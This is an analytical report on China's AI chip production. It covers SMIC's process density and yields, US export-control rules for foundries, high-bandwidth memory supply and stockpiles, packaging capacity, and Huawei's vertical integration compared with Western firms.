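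| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Finest metal pitch (nm) | Transistors per mm² (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 | 252 | 40 | about 93 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 32.5 | 113.4 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 | 240 | about 40 | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+4 (estimate) | 54 | 198 | – | 137.8 |
| SMIC N+5 (estimate) | 53 | 170 | about 34 | 163.6 |

SMIC's N+3 process is about 5% denser than TSMC's N6. The gate pitch is the same, so the whole difference comes from SMIC's shorter cells. SMIC saves height partly by placing the contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC does not do in N6. SMIC's fins are also taller and narrower, with a height 9.5 times their width, compared with 7.8 times for TSMC's. The analysts measured features of a few nanometres in a handful of slices, so they warn that the exact numbers are less reliable than the comparison.

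SMIC's N+3 process has a metal pitch of 32.5 nm, about 10% tighter than the 36 nm in Panther Lake, an Intel processor made on 18A. Intel can leave more room between the wires on the front of the chip because 18A delivers power from the back. N+3 still has 38% fewer transistors per square millimetre than the densest version of 18A.

SMIC is much further behind in power efficiency. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 W instead of 4.5 W, making it more than five times as efficient. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the foundries, because designers build small cores for efficiency and large ones for speed, and Apple's designs are better. The Kirin's smaller cores also failed to hold their rated top speeds, which suggests heat, power or stability limits them.

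A better process saves power mainly because its transistors reach the same speed at a lower voltage. The power that a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

Lowering the voltage by 20% therefore cuts this power by 36%. Density figures do not show this difference, so they make N+3 look closer to TSMC's current processes than it is in use. Ahmad and Wagner judge N+3 to be less mature and more expensive than even N6.

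### SMIC's next two processes

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a process after N+3, which they call N+4, could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre. That would match TSMC's 5 nm process, which entered volume production in 2020. SMIC would have to remove one of the five wiring tracks that run through each cell and move the cell's two kinds of transistor closer together. The pitch of one layer would shrink to about 35 nm, so that layer would need quadruple patterning instead of the double patterning it needs now. Another layer would need either quadruple patterning or a much coarser pitch, which would make the cells harder to connect.

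None of these changes is implausible on its own, and Intel achieved a similar gate pitch without EUV. But each makes the process less tolerant of small errors, and SMIC would have to get all of them right on the same wafer. The analysts therefore expect N+4 to take longer and cost more than N+3 did.

For N+5, SMIC would have to move the power wiring to the back of the chip. The signal wires on the front could then be spaced slightly further apart, making them easier to pattern, and the cells would be 14% shorter. But the fab would have to thin the wafer, line up new features on the back with transistors on the front, expose the contacts from behind and add metal there. SMIC has not shown that it can do any of this in production. The estimated density is 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to the faster, less dense version of Intel's 18A, but at a much higher cost.

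The analysts think shrinking beyond N+5 becomes unattractive without EUV, which is why Huawei plans to stack logic in layers with LogicFolding. They give no dates for either process, and SMIC has not confirmed either design.

### How many good dies a wafer yields

Density and power efficiency describe a single chip. The number of chips depends on wafers, die size and yield. For a round wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, a common approximation for the number of complete dies is

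dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S).

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off. For 700 mm² dies on a 300 mm wafer, the first term is about 101 and the second about 25, which leaves about 76 dies. About 30 of them work at a yield of 40%, and about 61 at a yield of 80%.

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. The table shows how many 700 mm² dies SMIC could make with all of this capacity.

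| SMIC's advanced capacity (wafers per month) | Good dies per month at 40% yield | Good dies per month at 80% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 (end of 2025) | 1.4 million | 2.7 million |
| 60,000 (2026) | 1.8 million | 3.7 million |
| 80,000 (2027) | 2.4 million | 4.9 million |

These are upper limits, because SMIC uses most of its advanced capacity for other chips, such as Huawei's phone processors. But Huawei needs only a small part of that capacity for its Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. That is about 1.46 million dies, or roughly one month of SMIC's capacity at a 40% yield. They forecast that memory would limit Ascend production once SMIC had expanded.

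Their article also states that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies a month. This can't be right for dies of this size, since 20,000 wafers have room for only about 1.5 million. At a 40% yield, they would give about 600,000 working dies a month, or 7 million a year.

Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei knows the yields. Patel and colleagues call them poor without giving a percentage. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of close to 40% for Huawei's newest AI chips, up from about 20% a year earlier. Such reports rely on anonymous sources, however, and often don't define a working die. Huawei can switch off defective cores and sell the rest of the chip, which raises the yield without improving manufacturing. A yield figure may also cover only the wafer or include packaging losses.

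Yields for chips of different sizes are not directly comparable. In a simple model where defects fall at random, a 40% yield on a 700 mm² die means 0.13 defects per square centimetre. The same fab would get a yield of about 83% on a phone processor the size of the Kirin 9030 (about 140 mm²). Phone chips are therefore better business for SMIC. To reach 80% on the large die, SMIC would have to eliminate about three-quarters of its defects.

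Huawei shrank the dies in the Ascend 950 to about 400 mm². In the same model, a wafer has room for about 143 dies of that size, and about 85 of them work at 0.13 defects per square centimetre. Those 85 have 60% more total area than the 30 good dies of 700 mm².

### The Ascend dies that TSMC made

While SMIC was still struggling to get production going, Huawei obtained its AI chips from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate the total at more than 2.9 million dies. Huawei could use these in the 910B, which has one die, or the 910C, which has two, so it had enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. At a 40% yield, SMIC would have needed more than two months to make that many dies, even using all the advanced capacity it had at the end of 2025.

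From September 2020, TSMC needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. The order for it had come through an intermediary. Reuters reported the same month that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

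The stockpile supported Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected it to run out within nine months. They also believe that Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and a server processor, with the processor made on the more advanced 5 nm process. If they are right, Huawei saved SMIC's capacity for its AI chips and got better server processors than SMIC could make.

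### The foundry due diligence rule

The Sophgo affair exposed a weakness in the export rules. A foundry had to know whether a chip exceeded the performance limits, but it relied on the customer for much of that information. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in January 2025 that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design files, and that the files may not show how fast the finished chip will be. A customer could also order a die that appeared to be within the limits, then have another company package several of them into a powerful processor.

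In earlier guidance, the bureau told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. That threshold was too high to catch every controlled chip. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes on a 7 nm process, has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a die the size of the 910C's (about 665 mm²) would have only about 44 billion transistors.

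The January 2025 rule relies on facts that are easier to check. If a foundry makes a logic chip on a 16/14 nm process or finer, or with non-planar transistors such as FinFETs, the rule presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. The foundry or packaging company then needs a licence to ship it unless it can overcome the presumption. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* describes three ways to do so:

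- **The designer's word.** A designer whom the US government has approved, or who meets its criteria for an "authorised" designer, attests that the chip is below the performance limits.
- **The foundry's own check.** The foundry packages the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed countries and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
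- **The packager's check.** One of 24 approved packaging companies gives the same assurance.

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot join. Chinese designers could still use the other two routes for smaller chips. At the A100's density, 30 billion transistors would fill a die of about 450 mm². The United States added 16 companies to the Entity List at the same time, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes. Sophgo was among them.

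### The change of November 2026

Chinese companies could also order chips through subsidiaries abroad. The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026) reports that two US senators, one from each party, asked the Trump administration in June to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for such subsidiaries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed this ban as part of a wider rule on AI chips and rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

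*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that the foundry's and the packager's checks no longer count for designers in China, Russia and other countries on US control lists, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The ultimate parent company's location also matters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by opening a design office in Europe. Only an approved or authorised designer can still overcome the presumption. Singaporean companies may apply for approval, but Chinese companies may not and therefore need an export licence however small their chips are.

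Within a day, TSMC ordered a halt to affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer has a licence, according to two anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still use the 28 and 40 nm processes if their chips have no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Samsung also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. Another source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect. China therefore probably lost some AI chips, though nobody has published the number.

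The rule also affects many chips that have little to do with AI. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) notes that it threatens 16 and 14 nm chips for phones, televisions and cars. These processes are more than ten years old. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, and they may lose work too because they mainly served smaller designers who lacked approval themselves.

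The new rule might also make SMIC's capacity scarcer. In 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC could devote more wafers to AI chips because Xiaomi and Oppo had phone processors made at TSMC. If these companies cannot get licences, they may want SMIC's capacity instead. But they can buy finished processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek, both approved designers, so the effect may be small. For Chinese AI chip designers, SMIC is the more obvious replacement for TSMC.

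Enforcement now depends more on who owns the designer, which can be harder to establish than a chip's transistor count. A shell company with hidden Chinese owners could still present itself as a Taiwanese or Japanese designer. To qualify as "authorised", such a designer must apply for approval, and the status lapses 180 days after the application. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes to the US government. TSMC's new guidance requires staff to investigate parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders from Taiwan, Europe and the United States.

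### From SMIC to Hua Hong

SMIC may not remain the only large Chinese foundry with a 7 nm-class process. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, a Shanghai chipmaking group, on government orders. Huawei is also building its own fabs. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that sanctions on SMIC alone will become less effective as more fabs learn its methods, and that designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head could benefit.

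A licence saves Hua Hong years of development by giving it recipes and design rules that already work, but it does not immediately give Hua Hong SMIC's yield. Two scanners or etching machines of the same model differ slightly, so Hua Hong's engineers will have to adjust the recipes to their own equipment and find their own sources of defects. They also need enough immersion scanners for the extra exposures. If those scanners come out of a limited national supply, a second foundry gives China more protection against sanctions on SMIC but adds less capacity than a new fab normally would.

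## High-bandwidth memory and chip packaging

A second foundry with SMIC's recipes could give Huawei more processor dies without giving it more AI chips. A die has room for very little memory, so a packaging company has to join it to HBM or some other fast memory. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but expected Huawei to leave some of these chips unfinished for lack of HBM.

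### Why the memory sits beside the processor

The Ascend 910C can perform 752 trillion 16-bit operations and read 3.2 trillion bytes from memory per second. To keep its arithmetic units fully busy, it has to perform about 235 operations for every byte it reads. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, the chip performs one multiplication and one addition for each two-byte parameter it reads. That is one operation per byte, so the chip uses less than half a percent of its arithmetic speed. Operators raise this share by serving many users at once, which lets the chip use each parameter many times per read, but every conversation also adds its own data for the chip to read.

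Engineers call this problem the memory wall. According to *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025), it arose because processors improved faster than memory chips.

More wires between the processor and the memory can carry more data at once. An ordinary memory module has 64 data lines, which run across a circuit board. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that currently earns its makers the most money, has 1,024. At 9.6 billion bits per second on each line, a typical speed according to Notebookcheck, one stack delivers about 1.2 TB/s. A circuit board has no room for so many wires, so they run through an interposer, a shared base under the processor and the memory stacks. The interposer is usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring and no transistors.

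### Building a memory stack

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. The maker etches holes three to five micrometres wide into each die and fills them with copper to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias. The maker then grinds the wafer until it is tens of micrometres thick, cuts it up, and stacks the good dies on a base die that passes data between the stack and the processor. Eight layers of HBM3E hold 24 GB and twelve hold 36 GB.

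Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and bond them one at a time with heat and pressure. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. This method is faster and removes heat better, but thin dies warp more easily with it. SK Hynix developed the compound over several years with the Japanese company NAMICS, which supplies it to no one else, so a competitor that copies the method has to develop its own compound.

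One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer succeeds with probability y, a stack of n layers works with probability yⁿ. At 99% per layer, 92% of eight-layer stacks and 89% of twelve-layer stacks work. At 95%, the figures are 66% and 54%.

Makers also have to test the dies before stacking them. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that only 35% of the dies CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, produces for eight-layer HBM3 are good. If it stacked them untested, fewer than one stack in 4,000 would work. With testing, they expect 70% of the stacks to work, for an overall yield of about 25%. CXMT therefore has to make about 33 dies for each working stack of eight. By these figures, it loses more dies in making them than in stacking them, although Wang, Xie and Patel call stacking its major obstacle.

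### Three suppliers and the control of December 2024

SK Hynix earned 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Two of these suppliers are in South Korea and one is in the United States, which makes HBM a chokepoint much like advanced manufacturing. But HBM is harder to police than lithography machines because a stack is about the size of a fingernail.

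On 2 December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on exports of HBM2E and later generations to China. Companies had until 31 December to comply. American officials and the press had discussed the restrictions for months. Samsung had HBM to sell because it had struggled to win orders from Western AI chip designers. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. They put its total shipments at 11.4 million and the Chinese stockpile, including stacks from other suppliers, at 13 million.

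Some HBM has reached China since then. Wang and colleagues describe intermediaries who ship it inside partly assembled modules that the controls do not cover. Buyers in China then remove the memory and package it with Chinese processors. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report that HBM was also shipped inside decoy processors and through Hong Kong, and that Huawei told some clients to find their own. Reuters' sources said that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

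### From stacks to finished chips

An Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory, or eight stacks of 16 GB. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped before the deadline would be enough for 875,000 chips if packaging never failed. At a packaging yield of 70%, the number of working chips is

7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 612,500,

or about 600,000. A few weeks of shipments could therefore supply almost as many 910Cs as Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in all of 2025. The failed packages would take 2.1 million stacks and 525,000 processor dies with them, unless the packager could salvage some.

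The 70% yield is an assumption. Epoch AI uses 80%, which gives 700,000 chips. Patel and colleagues say the full 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, but that figure leaves out packaging losses.

Epoch AI also estimates how much of the stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By then Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs from the stockpile. Including failed packages, these used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks Huawei saved part of the stockpile by using smuggled HBM in 2025.

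The total of 430,000 is well below Huawei's plan to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). Huawei would need another 1.7 million stacks to make up the difference at an 80% yield.

### CXMT in late 2026

The obvious Chinese supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker and the fourth-largest in the world. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 that year and had sent samples to Huawei. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported the same month that technical problems and pressure to use Chinese suppliers were delaying the plan. By June CXMT still could not supply eight-layer HBM3 reliably, and Wang and colleagues thought it might skip to HBM3E. At the end of August, The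 Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities.

Two anonymous sources told Reuters in October that CXMT expected to start limited production within two months, even though only 20–30% of its HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. They said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E in tests. This fits Zakaria's judgement in 2025 that CXMT's DRAM process was good enough for HBM up to HBM3. On 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

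CXMT has had little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. AI has made all memory scarce, and CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary DRAM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT's share prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect government pressure to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

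Estimates of CXMT's output are hard to compare. Patel and colleagues forecast about 2 million stacks for 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives 2.2 million stacks and 250,000–400,000 chips, although 400,000 chips would need 3.2 million stacks of the usual size. Epoch AI expects CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, to supply enough memory for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, which need only four larger stacks each, so about a million stacks would go into finished Huawei chips. Even this looks high if Downing is right, since the year was nearly over when he wrote.

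Later generations of HBM will be harder for CXMT to make. Zakaria expects CXMT to keep improving its DRAM without EUV for a while, as Micron did. From HBM4 onwards, however, the best base dies are made on advanced logic processes, which SK Hynix and Samsung use to reach higher speeds. CXMT could make the base die on a memory process instead, but would lose about 10% of the bandwidth. For HBM4E it would probably need both EUV machines and a better Chinese logic process, so China's limits in lithography and logic manufacturing affect its memory too.

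### Huawei's own memory designs

Huawei has designed two types of memory for the Ascend 950 series. The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT uses the faster HiZQ 2.0. Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, than to HBM. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. CXMT makes plenty of LPDDR, so Huawei can make the 950PR in large numbers and keep its HBM for the 950DT.

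The table breaks down Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 by source of memory. The figures for smuggled memory are the least certain, because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

| Chip | Memory | Likely source | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | LPDDR-like | CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM2E | Samsung stockpile, stretched by smuggled HBM in 2025 | 430,000 |
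| Ascend 950DT | HBM3 or better | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM3 or better | Smuggled | 80,000 |

By this estimate, half of Huawei's AI chips contain no HBM and only 16% contain Chinese HBM. Downing notes that Huawei has not named the source of the HBM it ships as its own. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a Chinese financial report, forecasts volume deliveries of the 950DT only at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, and attributes this timing to production capacity rather than demand.

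Huawei is also working on a more ambitious design, which it will present at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The design has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as standard HBM4, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026). It could therefore match HBM4's minimum bandwidth with each line running at 4 billion bits per second instead of 8 billion. This suits Huawei, whose suppliers have trouble making fast memory.

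The design has five layers, and Huawei joins whole wafers by hybrid bonding, which connects copper pads directly without solder. Because the wafers are bonded whole, Huawei cannot remove bad dies before stacking. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of the five-layer stacks would, before any bonding failures. The conference paper is evidence that Huawei can design such memory, but it does not show who could make it in volume.

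### Packaging in Taiwan and China

TSMC's largest CoWoS packages in 2026 have 5.5 times the area of a full lithography field, or about 4,700 mm². TSMC plans to reach 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. Larger packages let designers combine more processor dies and memory stacks in one chip.

Chinese packagers do not need to match TSMC's volume yet. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will sell about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, and TSMC also packages chips for AMD and others. Huawei's roughly 750,000 Ascends with HBM require much less packaging capacity. China's large packaging companies include JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC and JCET founded as a joint venture in 2014, offers packaging on silicon interposers, as TSMC does with CoWoS.

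China's gap with TSMC seems smaller in packaging than in wafer production. JP Morgan analysts cited by Tom's Hardware estimate that SMIC takes about six months to process a wafer of Ascend dies, compared with 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm-class wafer at TSMC. Packaging and module assembly take another two months in China, while CoWoS packaging takes TSMC one to two months.

Packaging involves much larger features than chipmaking. A through-silicon via is about a hundred times as wide as the spacing of SMIC's finest wires, so packagers can use old lithography machines. China also has decades of packaging experience, because foreign chip companies have long outsourced assembly there. Epoch AI finds that US export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding and cutting dies. They cover tools for filling vias and some tools for etching them, but Tokyo Electron's etching machines remain available,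 and the Chinese company AMEC advertises one that can make vias as narrow as one micrometre. Chinese companies are buying foreign tools while they can. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

Packaging will become harder as Huawei relies on it more. Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970 roughly four times as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the speedup would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package, so each failed package would waste more silicon and memory.

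### Which step limits output

If memory, dies and packaging lines are all available, the number of 910Cs that Huawei can make is

packaging yield × the smaller of (processor dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8).

JP Morgan expected Chinese fabs to make 800,000–850,000 large Ascend dies in 2026, enough for at most 425,000 packages. CXMT's forecast output of 2.2 million HBM stacks is enough for only 275,000 packages, so memory would limit production if Huawei had only Chinese HBM. Adding the 2.8 million stacks left in the stockpile would provide enough memory for 625,000 packages, more than the supply of dies would allow.

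A higher estimate of SMIC's output changes the answer again. If SMIC used a tenth of the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026, with a 40% yield, it would make about 2.2 million working dies a year. That is enough for 1.1 million packages, far more than the memory supply allows.

The behavior of companies and governments suggests that memory is the scarcer input. According to Patel and colleagues, China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. In September 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised prices by 20–50% as memory costs made it harder to expand production. CXMT would also have little reason to sell HBM3E at a 20% yield if its customers could easily get it elsewhere.

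The number of AI chips China can make in a given year therefore depends on memory supply as well as on design, manufacturing and lithography. More scanners at SMIC would have added few Ascends with HBM in 2026 if the finished dies had to wait for memory. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 as CXMT expands, leaving the performance of each chip as the larger problem. Huawei could then put more processor silicon in each package for the same amount of memory, but this would require more wafers from SMIC and could make manufacturing the limit again.

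## Why no Western company spans as many layers as Huawei

Huawei designs AI chips and some of the memory beside them, and it has reportedly invested in or placed engineers at companies that work on fabrication, packaging and lithography. Nvidia sells about four times as many AI chips, by Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, and leaves all of that other work to suppliers. Nvidia can buy each input from a specialist that serves the whole industry, which is usually cheaper than making it. Huawei lost access to most of those specialists in 2019 and 2020.

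### How design and manufacturing separated

The first chipmakers did almost everything themselves. In 1958 Jay Last and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian start-up, built their own camera for printing patterns on wafers. Texas Instruments grew its own silicon crystals and built much of its own equipment. By the 1980s chipmakers bought most machines and materials from specialists, but they still designed and manufactured their own chips. A company that does both is called an integrated device manufacturer.

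Outsiders needed a simple description of what a factory could make before they could design a chip for it. Around 1980 the American researchers Carver Mead and Lynn Conway reduced this description to a short set of design rules and taught students to use them. Small companies began to design chips without owning a factory, but they had to rent spare capacity from integrated manufacturers. These manufacturers often sold competing products, and they made their own chips first when demand was high.

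Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, founded TSMC in 1987 with money from Taiwan's government and the Dutch electronics group Philips. TSMC promised not to sell chips of its own, so designers could give it their plans without helping a rival. Nvidia, founded six years later, has always had other companies make its chips.

Rising costs then pushed older companies the same way. AMD split off its factories as GlobalFoundries in 2009. In 2015, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over IBM's chip factories. Three years later, GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7 nm process because it did not expect enough customers to pay for it.

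Philips once came closer to Huawei's span than any Western company does now. It made chips, co-founded ASML and initially held more than a quarter of TSMC. By 2010 it had given up its chip business and its stakes in both companies.

### Why specialists are usually cheaper

A large part of the cost of a new process is the same however many wafers the fab makes:

cost per wafer = F ÷ N + v

F is the cost of developing the process, N is the number of wafers made during its life, and v is the cost of making one more. Suppose development costs $5 billion. A foundry that sells 3 million wafers has to recover about $1,700 of that on each wafer, while a company that makes 300,000, all for its own products, has to recover almost $17,000.

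Idle machines add to the difference. A $20 billion fab written off over five years costs its owner $4 billion a year, however busy it is. That is about $6,700 per wafer at 50,000 wafers a month and $13,300 at half that output. A foundry with many customers can fill its fabs more easily, because some may order more when others order less. If n customers of equal size change their orders independently, the percentage variation in total orders is 1/√n of the variation in each customer's orders. With 25 customers whose orders each vary by 30%, the total varies by 6%. Orders are not independent when all customers want AI chips at once, but the fab is full in that case.

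Manufacturers also learn to raise their yield as they produce more chips. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found in 1994 that the cost of memory chips fell by about 20% with each doubling of a company's cumulative output. At that rate, a company that has made ten times as many chips as a competitor has less than half the competitor's unit cost. They also found that companies learned about three times as much from their own production as from the same amount of production by other companies.

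A company that spans several layers can also lose the trust of customers it competes with. Samsung made the processors for Apple's first iPhones while competing with Apple in phones, and Apple began moving the work to TSMC in 2014, during a long patent dispute with Samsung. A chipmaker that built lithography machines would face the same suspicion, since its rivals would have to tell it years ahead what they planned to manufacture.

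A chipmaker could not easily build EUV machines just for itself either. If it matched ASML's research spending of about €1.2 billion a quarter and built 20 machines a year, research would add €240 million to the cost of each, more than ASML charges for a standard EUV machine. This overstates the cost of EUV alone, because ASML's budget also covers other products, but a single chipmaker would still have to spread its research spending over far fewer machines than ASML does.

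The economist George Stigler argued in 1951 that companies in a young industry make their own inputs because the market is too small to support specialist suppliers, and that they hand this work over as the market grows. This describes the early chipmakers well. It also fits Huawei, because sanctions shrank its pool of suppliers to those in China, few of which were good enough.

### The nearest Western counterparts

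The table compares what each company does itself. Huawei has two rows because most of its apparent breadth comes from companies it does not openly own.

| Company | AI chip design | Wafer fabrication | HBM | Advanced packaging | Lithography machines | AI models and cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Mainly phone processors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Models, small cloud business |
| Intel | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Minor |
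| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | No | No | Models, some cloud services |
| Google | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| TSMC | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| ASML | No | No | No | No | Yes | Minority stake in Mistral |
| Huawei alone | Yes | Unconfirmed | Design only | No | No | Yes |
| Huawei with linked companies | Yes | Yes | In development | Yes | In development | Yes |

Samsung is the closest match. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* points out that Samsung makes its own memory, which Apple, Intel and Nvidia do not. It also owns SEMES, which makes cleaning and etching machines. However, Samsung has no data-centre accelerator that competes with Nvidia's, and it does not make lithography machines.

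The table understates Intel's involvement in lithography. Intel owns most of IMS Nanofabrication, the leading supplier of machines that draw patterns on masks with many electron beams, and TSMC has a minority stake. Fabs need such masks for EUV, but ASML makes the scanners that print the patterns on wafers. None of these six companies makes both chips and scanners.

By legal ownership, then, Huawei looks more like Google than Samsung. It designs chips, trains models and runs a cloud, while other companies do the manufacturing. The claim that Huawei spans more layers than any Western company depends on how much control it has over the other companies in its network.

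### Western plans to integrate further

Some Western companies are moving into neighbouring layers. Marvell, an American designer of networking chips, has announced that it will buy Lumentum, which makes lasers and other optical parts. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Hubble builds AI optics supply chain through minority stakes* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a wider effort by chipmakers to bring in optical technology. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would design its own accelerators with Broadcom. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and that December it put $2 billion into Synopsys. Neither stake gives Nvidia control.

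In January 2026 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have to build a "Terafab" for processors, memory and packaging. Such a plant would combine more steps than any American company now does, but it would still need scanners from ASML.

In October 2025 the San Francisco start-up Substrate announced that it was developing an X-ray lithography machine and planned to use it in its own fabs. It had printed test patterns by then but had not shown a working chip. If it succeeded, it would be the first modern Western company to make both advanced chips and the machines that print them.

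### What Huawei owns and what it influences

Huawei openly owns HiSilicon and Huawei Cloud, and it develops the Pangu family of AI models. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* reports that the cloud business grew by nearly 22% in 2023 and works with governments and telecom operators in several Asian countries. Huawei can use Ascend chips in its own cloud and AI models, as Google does with its TPUs.

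Huawei also invests in suppliers through Hubble (Habo in Chinese), the investment arm it set up in 2019. Hubble holds minority stakes in 22 optics companies alone, according to DIGITIMES. The stakes are often too small to give Huawei control. TrendForce's *Huawei-Related Firms Spur China’s Chip Buildout Across Materials, Photoresist, and EDA* (2025) lists stakes of 2% in HHCK, which makes packaging materials, and 4% in Vertilite, which makes semiconductors for optical links.

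Huawei may have more influence over its suppliers through its orders than through its shareholdings. Kharon, an American firm that investigates sanctions risks, examined the share prospectus of MaxOne, which makes tools for testing chips before packaging. For three years running, more than a third of MaxOne's sales went to an unnamed chip designer, "Company B". Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, invested in MaxOne in 2021, and a senior Huawei employee joined MaxOne's board a year later. Old job advertisements also named HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, as a customer. This evidence suggests that Company B is HiSilicon but doesn't prove it. Kharon found similar signs at five other companies.

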